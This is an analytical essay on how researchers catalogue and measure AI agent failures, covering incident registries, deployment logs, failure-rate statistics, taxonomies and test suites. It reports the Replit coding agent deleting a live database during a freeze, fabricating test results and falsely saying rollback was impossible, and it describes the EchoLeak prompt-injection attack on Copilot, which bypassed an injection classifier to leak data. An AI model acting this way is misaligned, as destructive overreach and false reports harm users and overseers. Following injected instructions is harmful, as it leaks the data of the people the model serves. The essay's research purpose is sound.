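# Vulnerability catalogues and deployment records as ways of studying AI agent failures

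## Two ways to record how AI agents fail

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, over several steps. When an agent fails, it often takes a wrong action, such as deleting a file, making a payment or emailing the wrong person, and people who build, buy or regulate agents want to know which wrong actions to expect. Researchers have two main ways of finding out. They can collect techniques that make agents fail, mostly by trying them, or they can record what happens while agents do real work, including the work that goes well. Both approaches produce lists of things that went wrong, so the two kinds of list are easy to confuse.

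Two events from the middle of 2025 show the difference. In July, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software. Fortune (2025), working from Lemkin's social media posts, reported that the agent deleted a live company database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to production systems, the ones a business runs on. No attacker appears in the accounts. According to the *SaaStr* page of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the agent also fabricated test results and wrongly stated that a rollback was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that also reverts database changes. According to a blog post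 by Vanlightly, Lemkin eventually tried it and got his data back.

The other event is EchoLeak, a flaw that the security firm Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions to Copilot. When the employee next asked Copilot for something, it could retrieve that email along with other material, follow the instructions and send internal data to the outsider, even if the employee had never clicked on the email. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker puts commands into material that the model will read, and the model treats them as if they came from its user. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes an attack that chained several bypasses, including one that evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection. Microsoft classified the flaw as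 critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the problem and that its customers were unaffected.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) code the deletion as realized harm, meaning a consequence that a real party suffered, and the leak as a demonstrated possibility. The title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is fair in the sense that the attack worked on a live product, but no one has documented a victim. The flaw rated "critical" therefore caused no known harm to customers, while the unrated deletion left a company temporarily without its database.

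Both labels are open to doubt, because the assurance about customers comes from Microsoft and the account of the deletion comes largely from Lemkin, the affected user. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports the deletion as something Lemkin "has claimed".

### Failures, vulnerabilities and the lists that hold them

A failure is an event in which an agent does something that its user, its owner or an affected third party had good reason not to want. It doesn't require an attacker or any damage. If the Replit agent had deleted a scratch copy of the database against instructions, that would also have been a failure, though little would have been lost. A failure mode is a type of failure, described so that people can recognise different events as instances of it. For example, "the agent runs a destructive command on live data although its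 instructions forbid changes" is a failure mode, and Lemkin's case is one instance. A vulnerability is a weakness that can lead to a failure, even if it never has outside a test.

These terms do not have sharp boundaries. Copilot barely counts as an agent under the definition above, because in the EchoLeak attack it was answering a single prompt and was not carrying out a longer task. Kumar and colleagues therefore label it an assistant. They still treat a request that leaks data as an act of the system if no human choice preceded it. That seems the sensible criterion, because Copilot rather than the user leaked the data.

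A vulnerability catalogue lists failure modes or vulnerabilities that someone has shown or argued to be possible. Much of the material comes from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. A deployment record contains observations of agents doing real work over a stated period. It covers all runs or a known sample of them, including uneventful ones. The uneventful runs are needed for the denominator of a failure rate, which is the number of runs, actions or hours in which the failure could have occurred.

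An incident registry lies between the two. It is a collection of individual events that became known, without the uneventful runs around them. The events are real, like those in a deployment record, but they arrive one at a time, because somebody noticed and somebody published. No newspaper reports the afternoon on which a coding agent left the database alone. (Some registries also admit demonstrations, which is how EchoLeak and the Replit deletion came to sit in the same one, and why such a registry needs a separate field for realized harm.)

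The same database deletion would look quite different in each of the three.

| | Vulnerability catalogue | Incident registry | Deployment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the entry describes | A type of failure: an agent with write access to live data deletes it despite a freeze | The event of July 2025, with SaaStr as the harmed party | One session among all sessions in a stated period |
| What it contains | Conditions needed, steps to reproduce, systems affected, possible fixes | Date, title, short summary, links to reports | Model version, task, permissions, whether a freeze was on, commands in order, outcome |
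| Why it is there | Someone showed or argued that it can happen | It became public | Every session, or every sampled session, is there |
| What a reader cannot learn from it | Whether it has happened in ordinary use | How many sessions under a freeze ended without a deletion | Whether a failure absent from the period is possible |

Two of the columns have real entries. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a list of ten risks for agentic applications. One category, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", covers an agent that, in Kumar and colleagues' wording, "uses a legitimate tool unsafely while remaining within its granted privileges". That would include the deletion if the agent had permission to delete, and it would also include many events that have never happened. The AI Incident Database lists the deletion itself as Incident 1152, dated 18 July 2025, with five reports attached.

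Only Replit could have compiled the deployment record, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the platform logged 60,000 agent sessions in July, the agent could write to a live database in 3,000 of them, and a freeze was in force in 200 of those. One deletion is then a rate of one in 60,000, one in 3,000 or one in 200, depending on which sessions are counted. The last rate is the relevant one for a user about to declare a freeze and leave the agent unattended. The rates would also change with the unit of analysis (what counts as one case), because a session may contain hundreds of tool calls and a single user may account for dozens of sessions. None of these rates can be calculated from Incident 1152 alone.

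### Precedents in software security and aviation

Software security already has separate lists for flaws that could be exploited and flaws that attackers have used. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list that gives each disclosed flaw in a software product an identifier. EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711. Its record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, names the product and the class of weakness. It also includes an assessment, made three days after publication, that lists the attack as automatable, its technical impact as total, and exploitation as "none". CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, maintains Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, a much shorter list of flaws that attackers have used. It has 1,726 entries, according to GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*.

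Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 per cent of the number of CVEs published in the same months. He did the count for VulnCheck, a company that sells data of this kind and keeps its own, broader list. Because exploitation often comes to light months or years after publication, this ratio is not the share of this year's flaws that attackers will ever use. The ratio was 1.9 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and had peaked at 2.7 per cent in late 2023. The number of newly exploited flaws still rose by 10 per cent from the previous half-year, but the number of published flaws rose by 45 per cent.

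The proportion of published flaws known to be exploited also depends on whose records are used. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9*, an analysis of the CISA list, found that the list contained only 0.5 per cent of all published flaws and omitted 94 per cent of those with evidence of exploitation. Together, these figures imply that roughly 8 per cent of published flaws had some evidence of use. Even at the highest of these figures, the large majority of published flaws have no known use, and a ranking based on how often researchers report each type would reflect the researchers' interests as well as the danger. For this reason, MITRE, which publishes an annual list of the most common and harmful software weaknesses, now has a separate ranking of the weaknesses behind exploited flaws.

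The analogy with agents fails when there is no attacker. The Replit deletion had none, so it doesn't naturally belong on a list of exploited flaws. Aviation is a better model for such events, since most of what goes wrong in aviation isn't caused by an attack.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send it confidential reports of unsafe events, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, grants limited immunity from penalties to people who file within ten days. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 2,068,784 reports up to the end of 2023. The ASRS has long said that these reports do not show how often unsafe events happen. In notes to its statistics for 1994, it explained that the reports are voluntary and are not a valid sample, so it could not specify how its database relates to the total number of incidents, or whether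 that relation had stayed the same over time.

The ASRS could provide a minimum count of events. Its database recorded 34,404 altitude overshoots from 1988 to 1994, so at least that many had happened, "and probably many more". According to the notes, a minimum is often all that decision makers need to see that a problem exists. The counts are less useful for comparing categories. About 96 per cent of reports came from pilots and roughly 3 per cent from controllers, so the database held many more pilot errors than controller errors. That difference largely reflects who files reports and is weak evidence of who makes mistakes. The FAA recommends using the reports to identify hazards and advises against using them to measure distributions or trends.

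Airlines also have something closer to a deployment record. Under a programme called Flight Operational Quality Assurance, they analyse data from flight recorders. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) notes that such data can be available for every flight of every properly equipped aircraft. An analyst can use them to compute how often crews descend too early per departure or flight hour, which a voluntary report may leave open. But the recorder does not capture what the pilot intended, so a voluntary report may be more useful for explaining why a crew descended too early. Agent logs are likely to have a similar gap, though perhaps a smaller one, since they may include text the agent generated before acting. That text may not fully reflect what produced the action.

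### What a study may ask

The precedents suggest four questions that a study of agent failures may try to answer: whether a given failure can happen, how often it happens, why it happens, and what harm it causes.

A single sound demonstration proves that a failure can happen. Aim Security made Copilot leak data, which proved that such a leak was possible, however many customers had never had one. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that a failure can't happen, since it shows only that the people who looked found nothing with the effort they made.

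To measure how often a failure happens, a researcher needs the total number of runs and a way to detect which ones failed, such as user reports, a rule, a human reviewer or another model. A rate based on user complaints would include only the failures that users noticed. Lemkin noticed that his database was gone, but if the agent had altered forty rows in it, he might have noticed nothing. A record based on complaints would then have counted the session as uneventful.

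Public accounts seldom contain the evidence needed to explain why an agent failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a framework for investigators, distinguishes system-related factors such as training data, contextual factors such as a prompt injection, and cognitive factors such as misunderstanding a request. To tell them apart, the framework calls for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. For the Replit deletion, the press had mainly Lemkin's posts and the agent's replies to his questions. The agent admitted fault in those replies, but it had also wrongly said that no rollback was possible, so its account of its reasons deserves no special trust. Researchers who want to know both how often agents fail and why generally have to arrange for logging before the agents start work. A planned study of this sort is a field study if it takes place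 where people use the agents and involves real users or real consequences.

The damage a failure does is the hardest of the four to judge from any list, partly because it changes after the event. On the day of the deletion, Lemkin had apparently lost everything in the database, but after the rollback he had lost only some time and, presumably, some confidence in the product. A record made before the rollback would have greatly overstated the loss. Small failures are plentiful, but counting them may not be a reliable way to measure the rare serious ones. Aviation analysts have tried this approach for decades because fatal accidents are too few to give timely feedback. The National Research Council noted that, as of 2009, nobody had shown that changes in the rates of incidents or non-fatal accidents predict changes in the rate of fatal ones.

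## What a count of failures can and cannot show

If a vendor promises that its agent will never delete live data during a freeze, one deletion proves the promise false. A deletion in a tester's sandbox also counts if the agent there had the same model, tools and permissions as the product. But one failure is very weak evidence about a rate, even when the number of sessions is known. In the invented Replit log, one deletion occurred in 200 sessions under a freeze, which suggests a rate of 0.5 per cent. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval (a range from a method that includes the true value in at least 95 per cent of repeated studies) runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per cent, so the log is compatible with anything from one deletion in nearly 8,000 such sessions to one in 36.

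### Which failures reach the list

The number of entries for a failure mode depends on how often the failure happens and on the chance that somebody records it:

expected entries = number of events × chance that an event is recorded

A catalogue can hold more entries for the rarer of two failures, as an invented example shows. In failure A, an agent overwrites a few rows of a spreadsheet with wrong values. This happens 1,000 times in a year, and 1 per cent of the cases reach the catalogue. In failure B, an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger. This happens 20 times in the same year, and 80 per cent of the cases reach the catalogue. The catalogue will hold 10 entries for A and 16 for B. Someone who ranks the two by their entries will conclude that B is more common, although A is 50 times as common.

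Dividing each count by the chance that such a failure is recorded would recover the true numbers, 1,000 and 20. Researchers can do this when they know how the sampling worked. *The incidence, root-causes, and outcomes of adverse events in surgical units*, a Dutch study of patient records, oversampled patients who had died and patients from university hospitals. Its reviewers found 744 adverse events in 7,926 records, or more than nine per hundred. They then weighted each record by the inverse of its chance of selection, and estimated that surgical adverse events occurred in 3.6 per cent of admissions and non-surgical ones in 2.1 per cent. Nobody knows the chance that a user will post about an agent's mistake, so people who compile registries cannot calculate such weights.

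Analysts could guess how many cases went unreported. For suspected side effects of drugs, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating the analysis with the number of cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for under-reporting. This is a reasonable way to check whether a conclusion about one side effect is robust, but it can't correct a ranking. Multiplying both counts by ten changes 10 for A and 16 for B to 100 and 160, which leaves them in the same wrong order.

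The chance that a failure is recorded is the product of several chances. If users notice 10 per cent of the spreadsheet errors and report 20 per cent of those, and an editor accepts half of the reports, then 1 per cent of the errors are recorded, as assumed above. The last step can exclude most reports. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20 per cent of the reports that people submit to the aviation reporting system enter its database.

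Any of these chances can change while the agents stay the same. If a well-publicised accident makes users three times as likely to report spreadsheet errors, the entries for A will rise from 10 to 30. Software vulnerability counts have this problem too. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013), a presentation on such statistics, gives examples of how a single researcher can shift them significantly. An article from USENIX, a computing association, warns against concluding from a rise in CVE entries that security is getting worse.

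### When nobody has seen a failure

Suppose that a company has run an agent for 2,000 sessions and seen no failures of some kind. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If each session fails with probability p, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

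(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 2,000 sessions it gives 0.15 per cent, or one failure in about 667 sessions.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the gallbladder and appendix. No series had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series. They considered it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on a single series like these.

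The rule assumes that the detector catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the chance of a detected failure in a session is p/2, and the bound on p doubles to 0.3 per cent. If it catches one in ten, the bound is 1.5 per cent. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

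The upper bound can be misleading as a cautious estimate of the failure rate, because it also depends on how much the agent has been tested. An agent with no failures in 200 sessions has a bound of 1.5 per cent, ten times that of an agent with none in 2,000, even if both fail equally often.

The bound can also lead to a less cautious decision. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, describe the case of Casey, a newborn child of one of them, who tested positive for a serious disorder that affects perhaps one baby in 250,000. The hospital's test was new, and all 13,000 babies screened earlier had tested negative. If the test never gave false positives, Casey certainly had the disorder. If the false-positive rate was at its upper bound of 3 in 13,000, the probability was only 1.7 per cent, so assuming the worst about the test made the disorder seem unlikely.

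The three preferred a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a prior belief. Their main prior was equivalent to having already seen one false positive in 1,000 tests. Adding 13,000 tests with no false positives gave an expected false positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3 per cent probability that Casey had the disorder. With the same prior for the agent, 2,000 sessions without a failure would give an expected failure rate of 1 in 3,000, or 0.03 per cent.

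The estimate depends heavily on the prior. When Smith and colleagues kept the prior mean at 1 in 1,000 but gave the prior more weight, the estimate rose from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 2,300. An analyst who uses this method should show the results for several priors. The upper bound needs no prior, which is a good reason to report it, as long as readers don't mistake it for the expected rate.

### Many sessions from few users

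The sessions in a deployment record are rarely independent. Suppose the 2,000 sessions came from 40 users with 50 sessions each. Some users never let the agent touch a live database, so their 50 sessions will contain no deletions, whatever the agent is like. A fifty-first session with one of them would add little information.

Statisticians express this with an intra-cluster correlation, ρ. Here the clusters are users. The correlation is 0 if two sessions with the same user are no more alike than sessions with different users, and 1 if all of a user's sessions have the same outcome. With m sessions per user, the design effect is:

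design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the effective sample, which is roughly the number of independent sessions that would provide the same information. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The effective sample is then about 339 sessions, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.9 per cent, six times the original figure. If the detector also misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to about 1.8 per cent.

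The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Effective sessions | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.0185 | 1.9 | 1,049 | 0.29% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 339 | 0.9% |
| 0.288 | 15.1 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 7.5% |

Two of these values come from medicine. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, calculated correlations between patients in the same practice for 112 variables across 73 practices. The median was 0.0185, but the correlation for having had a recent creatinine test was 0.288, because testing depended largely on the practice. The correlation between agent failures for the same user could be close to either value. Permissions and working habits differ between users, which should raise it.

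A record without failures cannot show how strongly outcomes are correlated within users, because every session has the same outcome and there is no variation to compare within and between users. It is sensible to report the effective sample size for a range of correlations instead. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation* did this for its survey of 536 participants, because its data no longer showed which section each participant belonged to. Correlations from 0.01 to 0.10 gave effective sample sizes from 373 down to 100.

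Unequal use reduces the effective sample further. If one of the 40 users accounts for 1,000 of the 2,000 sessions, the mean is still 50 sessions per user, but it no longer describes the data well. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends using the mean cluster size when sizes vary little and the maximum as a conservative choice. With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 100.9, the effective sample is about 20 sessions, and the upper bound is about 14 per cent. A suitable bound is higher than the 0.9 per cent calculated from the mean, but probably lower than 14 per cent.

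Once some failures have occurred, analysts can estimate the uncertainty from the data with clustered standard errors, which Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for language-model tests whose questions are related. Forty users may be too few for this. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark study, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, below which the standard errors tend to be too small.

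### False alarms

Nobody can read a million sessions, so a platform that large needs a detector to pick out the failures. Two numbers describe the detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of failures it flags, and specificity is the share of uneventful sessions it leaves unflagged.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of the million sessions contain a failure, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99.5 per cent. It correctly flags 80 failures, but it also wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the 999,900 sessions without a failure, or about 5,000. Only 1.6 per cent of the roughly 5,080 flags are real failures. Treating every flag as a failure would give a rate of 0.51 per cent, about 50 times the true rate of 0.01 per cent.

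The Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, removes this bias if the detector's accuracy is known. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two sources of flags. Let t be the true failure rate, F the share of sessions with a flag, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Then:

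F = Se × t + (1 − Sp) × (1 − t)

The first term covers failures that the detector catches and the second covers false alarms. Collecting the terms in t gives F = t × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and so:

t = (F + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With the invented figures, F is 0.0050795. The correction gives (0.0050795 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.0000795 / 0.795 = 0.0001, which is the true rate of 0.01 per cent.

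Now suppose the analyst believes the specificity is 99.49 per cent, an error of one hundredth of a percentage point. The numerator becomes 0.0050795 − 0.0051, which is negative, and the estimate is minus 26 failures. If the analyst instead assumes 99.51 per cent, an equal error in the other direction, the estimate is 226. An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate much less. Assuming 70 per cent instead of 80 gives 114 failures.

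Because nearly all sessions are uneventful, a change of a hundredth of a percentage point in the specificity changes the number of false alarms by about 100, which is as many as there are failures. To measure the specificity to within that margin with 95 per cent confidence, reviewers would have to label about 1.9 million uneventful sessions, more than the platform has. Even if both accuracy figures were known perfectly, the estimate would still be uncertain, since the number of false alarms varies by chance. Edwards and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of about 89 failures around the estimate of 100.

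The same thing happens with real data. Edwards and colleagues corrected the results of a rapid HIV test given to 225 pregnant women, 12 of whom tested positive. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence from 5.3 to 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Their estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 people without HIV. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model as the detector. The specificity for one catalogue of films was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

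Some analysts replace negative estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does. In the invented case, that would mean reporting 100 failures as none. It is more useful to treat a negative estimate as a sign that the assumed accuracy is wrong or that random variation is too large for the estimate to be reliable.

The correction works well for common failures. If 10 per cent of sessions failed and the analyst made the same mistake about the specificity, the estimate would be 9.99 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers, where the outcome of interest is often common enough for the correction to work well. It also shows how to divide a limited number of human labels between the two accuracy measures to make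 the confidence interval as short as possible.

For rare failures, it is better to have people check the flags. Reading the 5,080 flagged sessions would reveal the 80 real failures, and the detector's specificity would no longer matter. It would not reveal the 20 failures that the detector missed among nearly 995,000 unflagged sessions. A random sample of 5,000 of these would probably contain none of them. By the rule of three, the reviewers could then conclude only that the detector had missed at most about 600 failures, in addition to the 80 they had found.

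### Tool calls, sessions and users

Changing the unit of analysis can change a failure rate more than a hundredfold. In another invented deployment, 500 users run 10,000 sessions, and the agent makes 40 tool calls in each. It makes 100 unauthorised calls, spread over 20 sessions with 15 users. Failures therefore occur in 0.025 per cent of tool calls and 0.2 per cent of sessions, and affect 3 per cent of users. All three rates are correct, but a vendor will probably prefer to report the lowest.

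Failure rates per call and per session cannot be converted into one another without knowing how the failures are distributed. If each call failed independently with a probability of 0.025 per cent, about 1 per cent of sessions would contain a failure. Only 0.2 per cent do, because an agent that makes one unauthorised call tends to make several. Adverse events in hospitals cluster in the same way. *The occurrence of adverse events in low-risk non-survivors*, a study of paediatric intensive care, reported 25 adverse events among 12 children, 10 of whom had at least one.

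The unit used to count failures can change how two agents compare. Suppose that one agent needs 10 tool calls for a task and another needs 100, and that each fails once in 1,000 tasks. The second agent then fails a tenth as often per call, but a user runs the same risk per task with either. The task or session is therefore the right unit for that user. An engineer who wants to know which tool is causing failures may have good reason to count calls.

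All parts of a calculation must also use the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions, measured its detector's sensitivity as the share of failure patterns found, but counted flags per turn of conversation. The study therefore treats its corrected rates as rough orders of magnitude. Counting smaller units also does not add information by itself. If 2,000 sessions of 40 calls each pass without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.00375 per cent per call. Over 40 calls, that comes to 0.15 per cent per session, the same bound as counting by session gives.

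### Rare severe failures and attackers

Even an accurate failure rate can mislead if failures differ greatly in severity. Suppose that an agent makes a £10 mistake in 1 per cent of sessions and a £1 million mistake in one session out of 100,000. The small mistakes cost an average of 10 pence per session and the large one costs £10, so about 99 per cent of the expected loss comes from the large one. Researchers who studied 2,000 sessions would have a 98 per cent chance of never seeing it. They would find about 20 small mistakes and accurately estimate the failure rate at 1 per cent, but miss the source of nearly all the expected loss.

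More sessions would eventually reveal a failure missing from a deployment record if future use resembled past use, but an attacker can change how the agent is used. The overall failure rate is an average of the failure rates under different conditions, weighted by the share of sessions in which each condition holds. In a deployment record, ordinary use determines those shares. An attacker who finds a condition under which the agent nearly always fails can make that condition common and so raise the overall rate.

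Suppose an agent leaks data in nine out of ten sessions in which it reads a document with a peculiar wording, and the wording ordinarily appears in one session in ten million. A record of a million sessions would most likely show no leaks, and the rule of three would put the leak rate below 3 in a million. Then someone discovers the wording and plants it in documents that the agent will read for 5,000 users. The agent leaks data for about 4,500 of them, even though it has not changed and the old record was accurate.

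Security assessors have long had to judge the likelihood of attacks that have no useful history. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US standards agency NIST, scores the likelihood of an attack using evidence, experience and judgement about matters such as the attacker's intent and capability. A footnote quoted in the FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* states that this score is not a likelihood in the statistical sense. The FAIR Institute, which promotes quantitative risk analysis, objects that assessors can estimate real probabilities without large amounts of historical data. In *Examining a Defense of NIST 800-30*, it argues that these estimates can include expected changes in the threat.

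That seems right, but this kind of estimate needs a model of the attacker as well as a record of the agent. For the invented leak, we would need to know how likely somebody is to find the wording and how many users they could then reach, and a million sessions without incident don't show either.

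## Deliberate searches for failure: taxonomies, test suites and red-teaming

A deployment record is likely to miss failures that only an attacker would trigger, so finding them requires a deliberate search. Many searches start from a taxonomy, a list of failure modes sorted into categories, and the tests will probably miss any failure mode the taxonomy omits. The taxonomy's source therefore matters, and researchers mostly rely on expert judgement, records of agents at work, or bug reports.

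### How researchers compile lists of failure modes

In threat modelling, experts ask how each part of a system could fail or be abused. OWASP's list of ten risks for agentic applications came largely from this kind of work. Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy of agent failures in 2025, drawing on its tests of Microsoft's own systems and on conversations with outside practitioners. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, includes both attacks that have happened and ones researchers have demonstrated.

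The main advantage of threat modelling is that experts can list failures before they happen, which is useful for a new kind of agent that has no bug reports yet. But experts can only list the failures they think of, and security experts tend to think of attackers. ATLAS, for example, leaves out accidents by design.

Some lists add severity ratings, which readers may mistake for measurements. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a literature review, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) rate twelve examples of agent failures, five as critical and seven as high. They say the ratings are their own illustrative judgements. They consider the scope of the harm, whether it could be reversed, how autonomously the agent was acting and how easily someone could have noticed in time, but not how likely the failure is. The ratings also assume a typical high-stakes setting. For example, an agent that deletes active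 files because their names match "old" is rated high, but the same failure would be a nuisance in someone's downloads folder.

Other researchers start from traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did during a run, and label what went wrong. Cemri and colleagues (2025) used traces from seven agent frameworks to build a well-known taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) identifies ten failure modes in three groups: faults of reasoning, such as overlooking relevant information from earlier in the run; faults of control flow, such as repeating a step or stopping too soon; and faults of action, such as calling a tool incorrectly.

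A trace can reveal a failure that caused no error message or complaint, such as an agent ignoring an instruction at step 12, even if it recovered by step 20. But many of these traces come from benchmark tasks with a known right answer, and the researchers look for why the agent missed it. None of the ten failure modes covers disclosing data or acting without permission, so an agent that booked the right flight but also sent the user's passport to a stranger might count as a success. Bi and colleagues also based their taxonomy partly on the categories of Cemri and colleagues, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the categories are right.

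Labelling traces is also hard, because the mistake that ruins a run may come long before anything visibly goes wrong. When Bi and colleagues asked language models to name the fault in a trace, the best, GPT-5.1, was right 18.15 per cent of the time. Their own tool, which turns the trace into a graph of steps and then checks for each failure mode separately, was right between 28 and 54 per cent of the time on their dataset. Even at the upper end, anyone using it to count types of failure would get a wrong diagnosis in nearly half of the cases.

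Bug reports come from developers and users who ran into a problem. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for agent software with more than 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and at least 30 reported issues. They dropped everything not written in Python and checked the rest by hand, which left 40 projects. Deciding what counts as agent software was difficult. Two annotators' agreement at first had a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After revising their criteria, they reached 0.83.

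The researchers took closed issues from these projects, along with the accepted code changes that fixed them. They used GPT-4.1 to help remove items that were not about faults, which left 13,602. They then read a random sample of 385 and sorted them into 34 types of fault. The two largest root causes were data in a format that the receiving code did not expect (28.0 per cent) and changes in other software on which the agent depended (21.9 per cent). The sample is large enough to estimate the share of any type to within about five percentage points. An expert list cannot provide such frequencies, but these describe only documented bugs in popular Python projects, not how often agents fail in use.

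The filters can also exclude failures that matter particularly for agents. Shah and colleagues treated user mistakes and reports that nobody could reproduce as noise, which is sensible for ordinary software. But an agent built on a language model may act differently each time, and developers might well close a report about a deletion that happens once in 200 sessions because they cannot reproduce it. Requiring a code change can also exclude agent failures, since there may be nothing in the code to change if the model chose badly. And 234 of the 385 items came from frameworks, the software developers use to build agents, while only 37 came from finished applications.

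The researchers also surveyed 145 developers, and 83.8 per cent of respondents said that the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. Some suggested adding semantic failures, where everything runs but the result is wrong, and coordination problems between agents. Neither kind necessarily causes a crash, so it is unsurprising that a study of bug fixes under-represented them.

A list of failures can also mix causes with consequences. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, criticises earlier taxonomies for putting prompt injection next to unauthorised access, although the first is a source of risk and the second is a result. An event can then belong in both categories, and its place depends on which one the coder thinks of first. The paper proposes three labels for every event: the source of the risk, what the agent did, and the real-world harm.

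For EchoLeak, the source would be instructions hidden in an email, the failure would be unauthorised disclosure, and the harm would be a loss of confidentiality. For the Replit deletion, the source would be an internal failure of the agent, the failure would be an action beyond what it should have taken, and the harm would be damage to the user's system. With separate labels, a researcher can count disclosures without deciding how many were attacks. For EchoLeak, though, the harm label can only describe harm that might have followed.

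### From a list to a test suite

Testing for a failure mode requires a task, an environment in which the failure could occur, and a way to check whether it did. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, provides these for prompt injection. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as handling email, and 629 security cases, in which the agent works on an ordinary task while some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instruction. Software then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted and, separately, whether it finished the user's task. The second check is needed because an agent that refused to read any email would resist every attack but be useless.

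The 629 cases are combinations of a smaller set of tasks and a smaller set of attacker goals. Because they reuse the same tasks and goals, they provide less information than 629 independent cases would, as with repeated sessions from the same user.

Unlike a list of failures, a test suite can give a failure rate, but that rate depends on which cases its authors choose to include. Zhan and colleagues tested agents on 1,054 cases of injected instructions, and an agent based on GPT-4 followed them in roughly a quarter, according to Syed and colleagues. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. It would also have been lower if the suite had included more cases of the kind that GPT-4 resisted. Nobody weighted the cases by how often each situation arises in use, and the right weights would be hard to determine for attacks.

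Bi and colleagues built their test set from runs in which an agent had completed its task. They inserted a fault, such as a repeated step, into each run and made sure that the task then failed. Each resulting trace therefore has a known cause of failure, which traces collected from real use usually lack. However, the researchers chose how often to insert each fault, so its share of the dataset does not reflect how common it is in real use.

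A list of possible failures can also be used to check existing systems. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) compares the documentation of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, with that of the platforms on which developers run them. The platforms may stop or replace a running program at any time, but LangGraph agents are meant to remember conversations and resume unfinished work. The researchers derived 14 obligations from these conflicts, including that an agent's saved conversations must survive a restart. At that point they had a list of possible failures, much like one an expert would write, but no data on how often each occurred.

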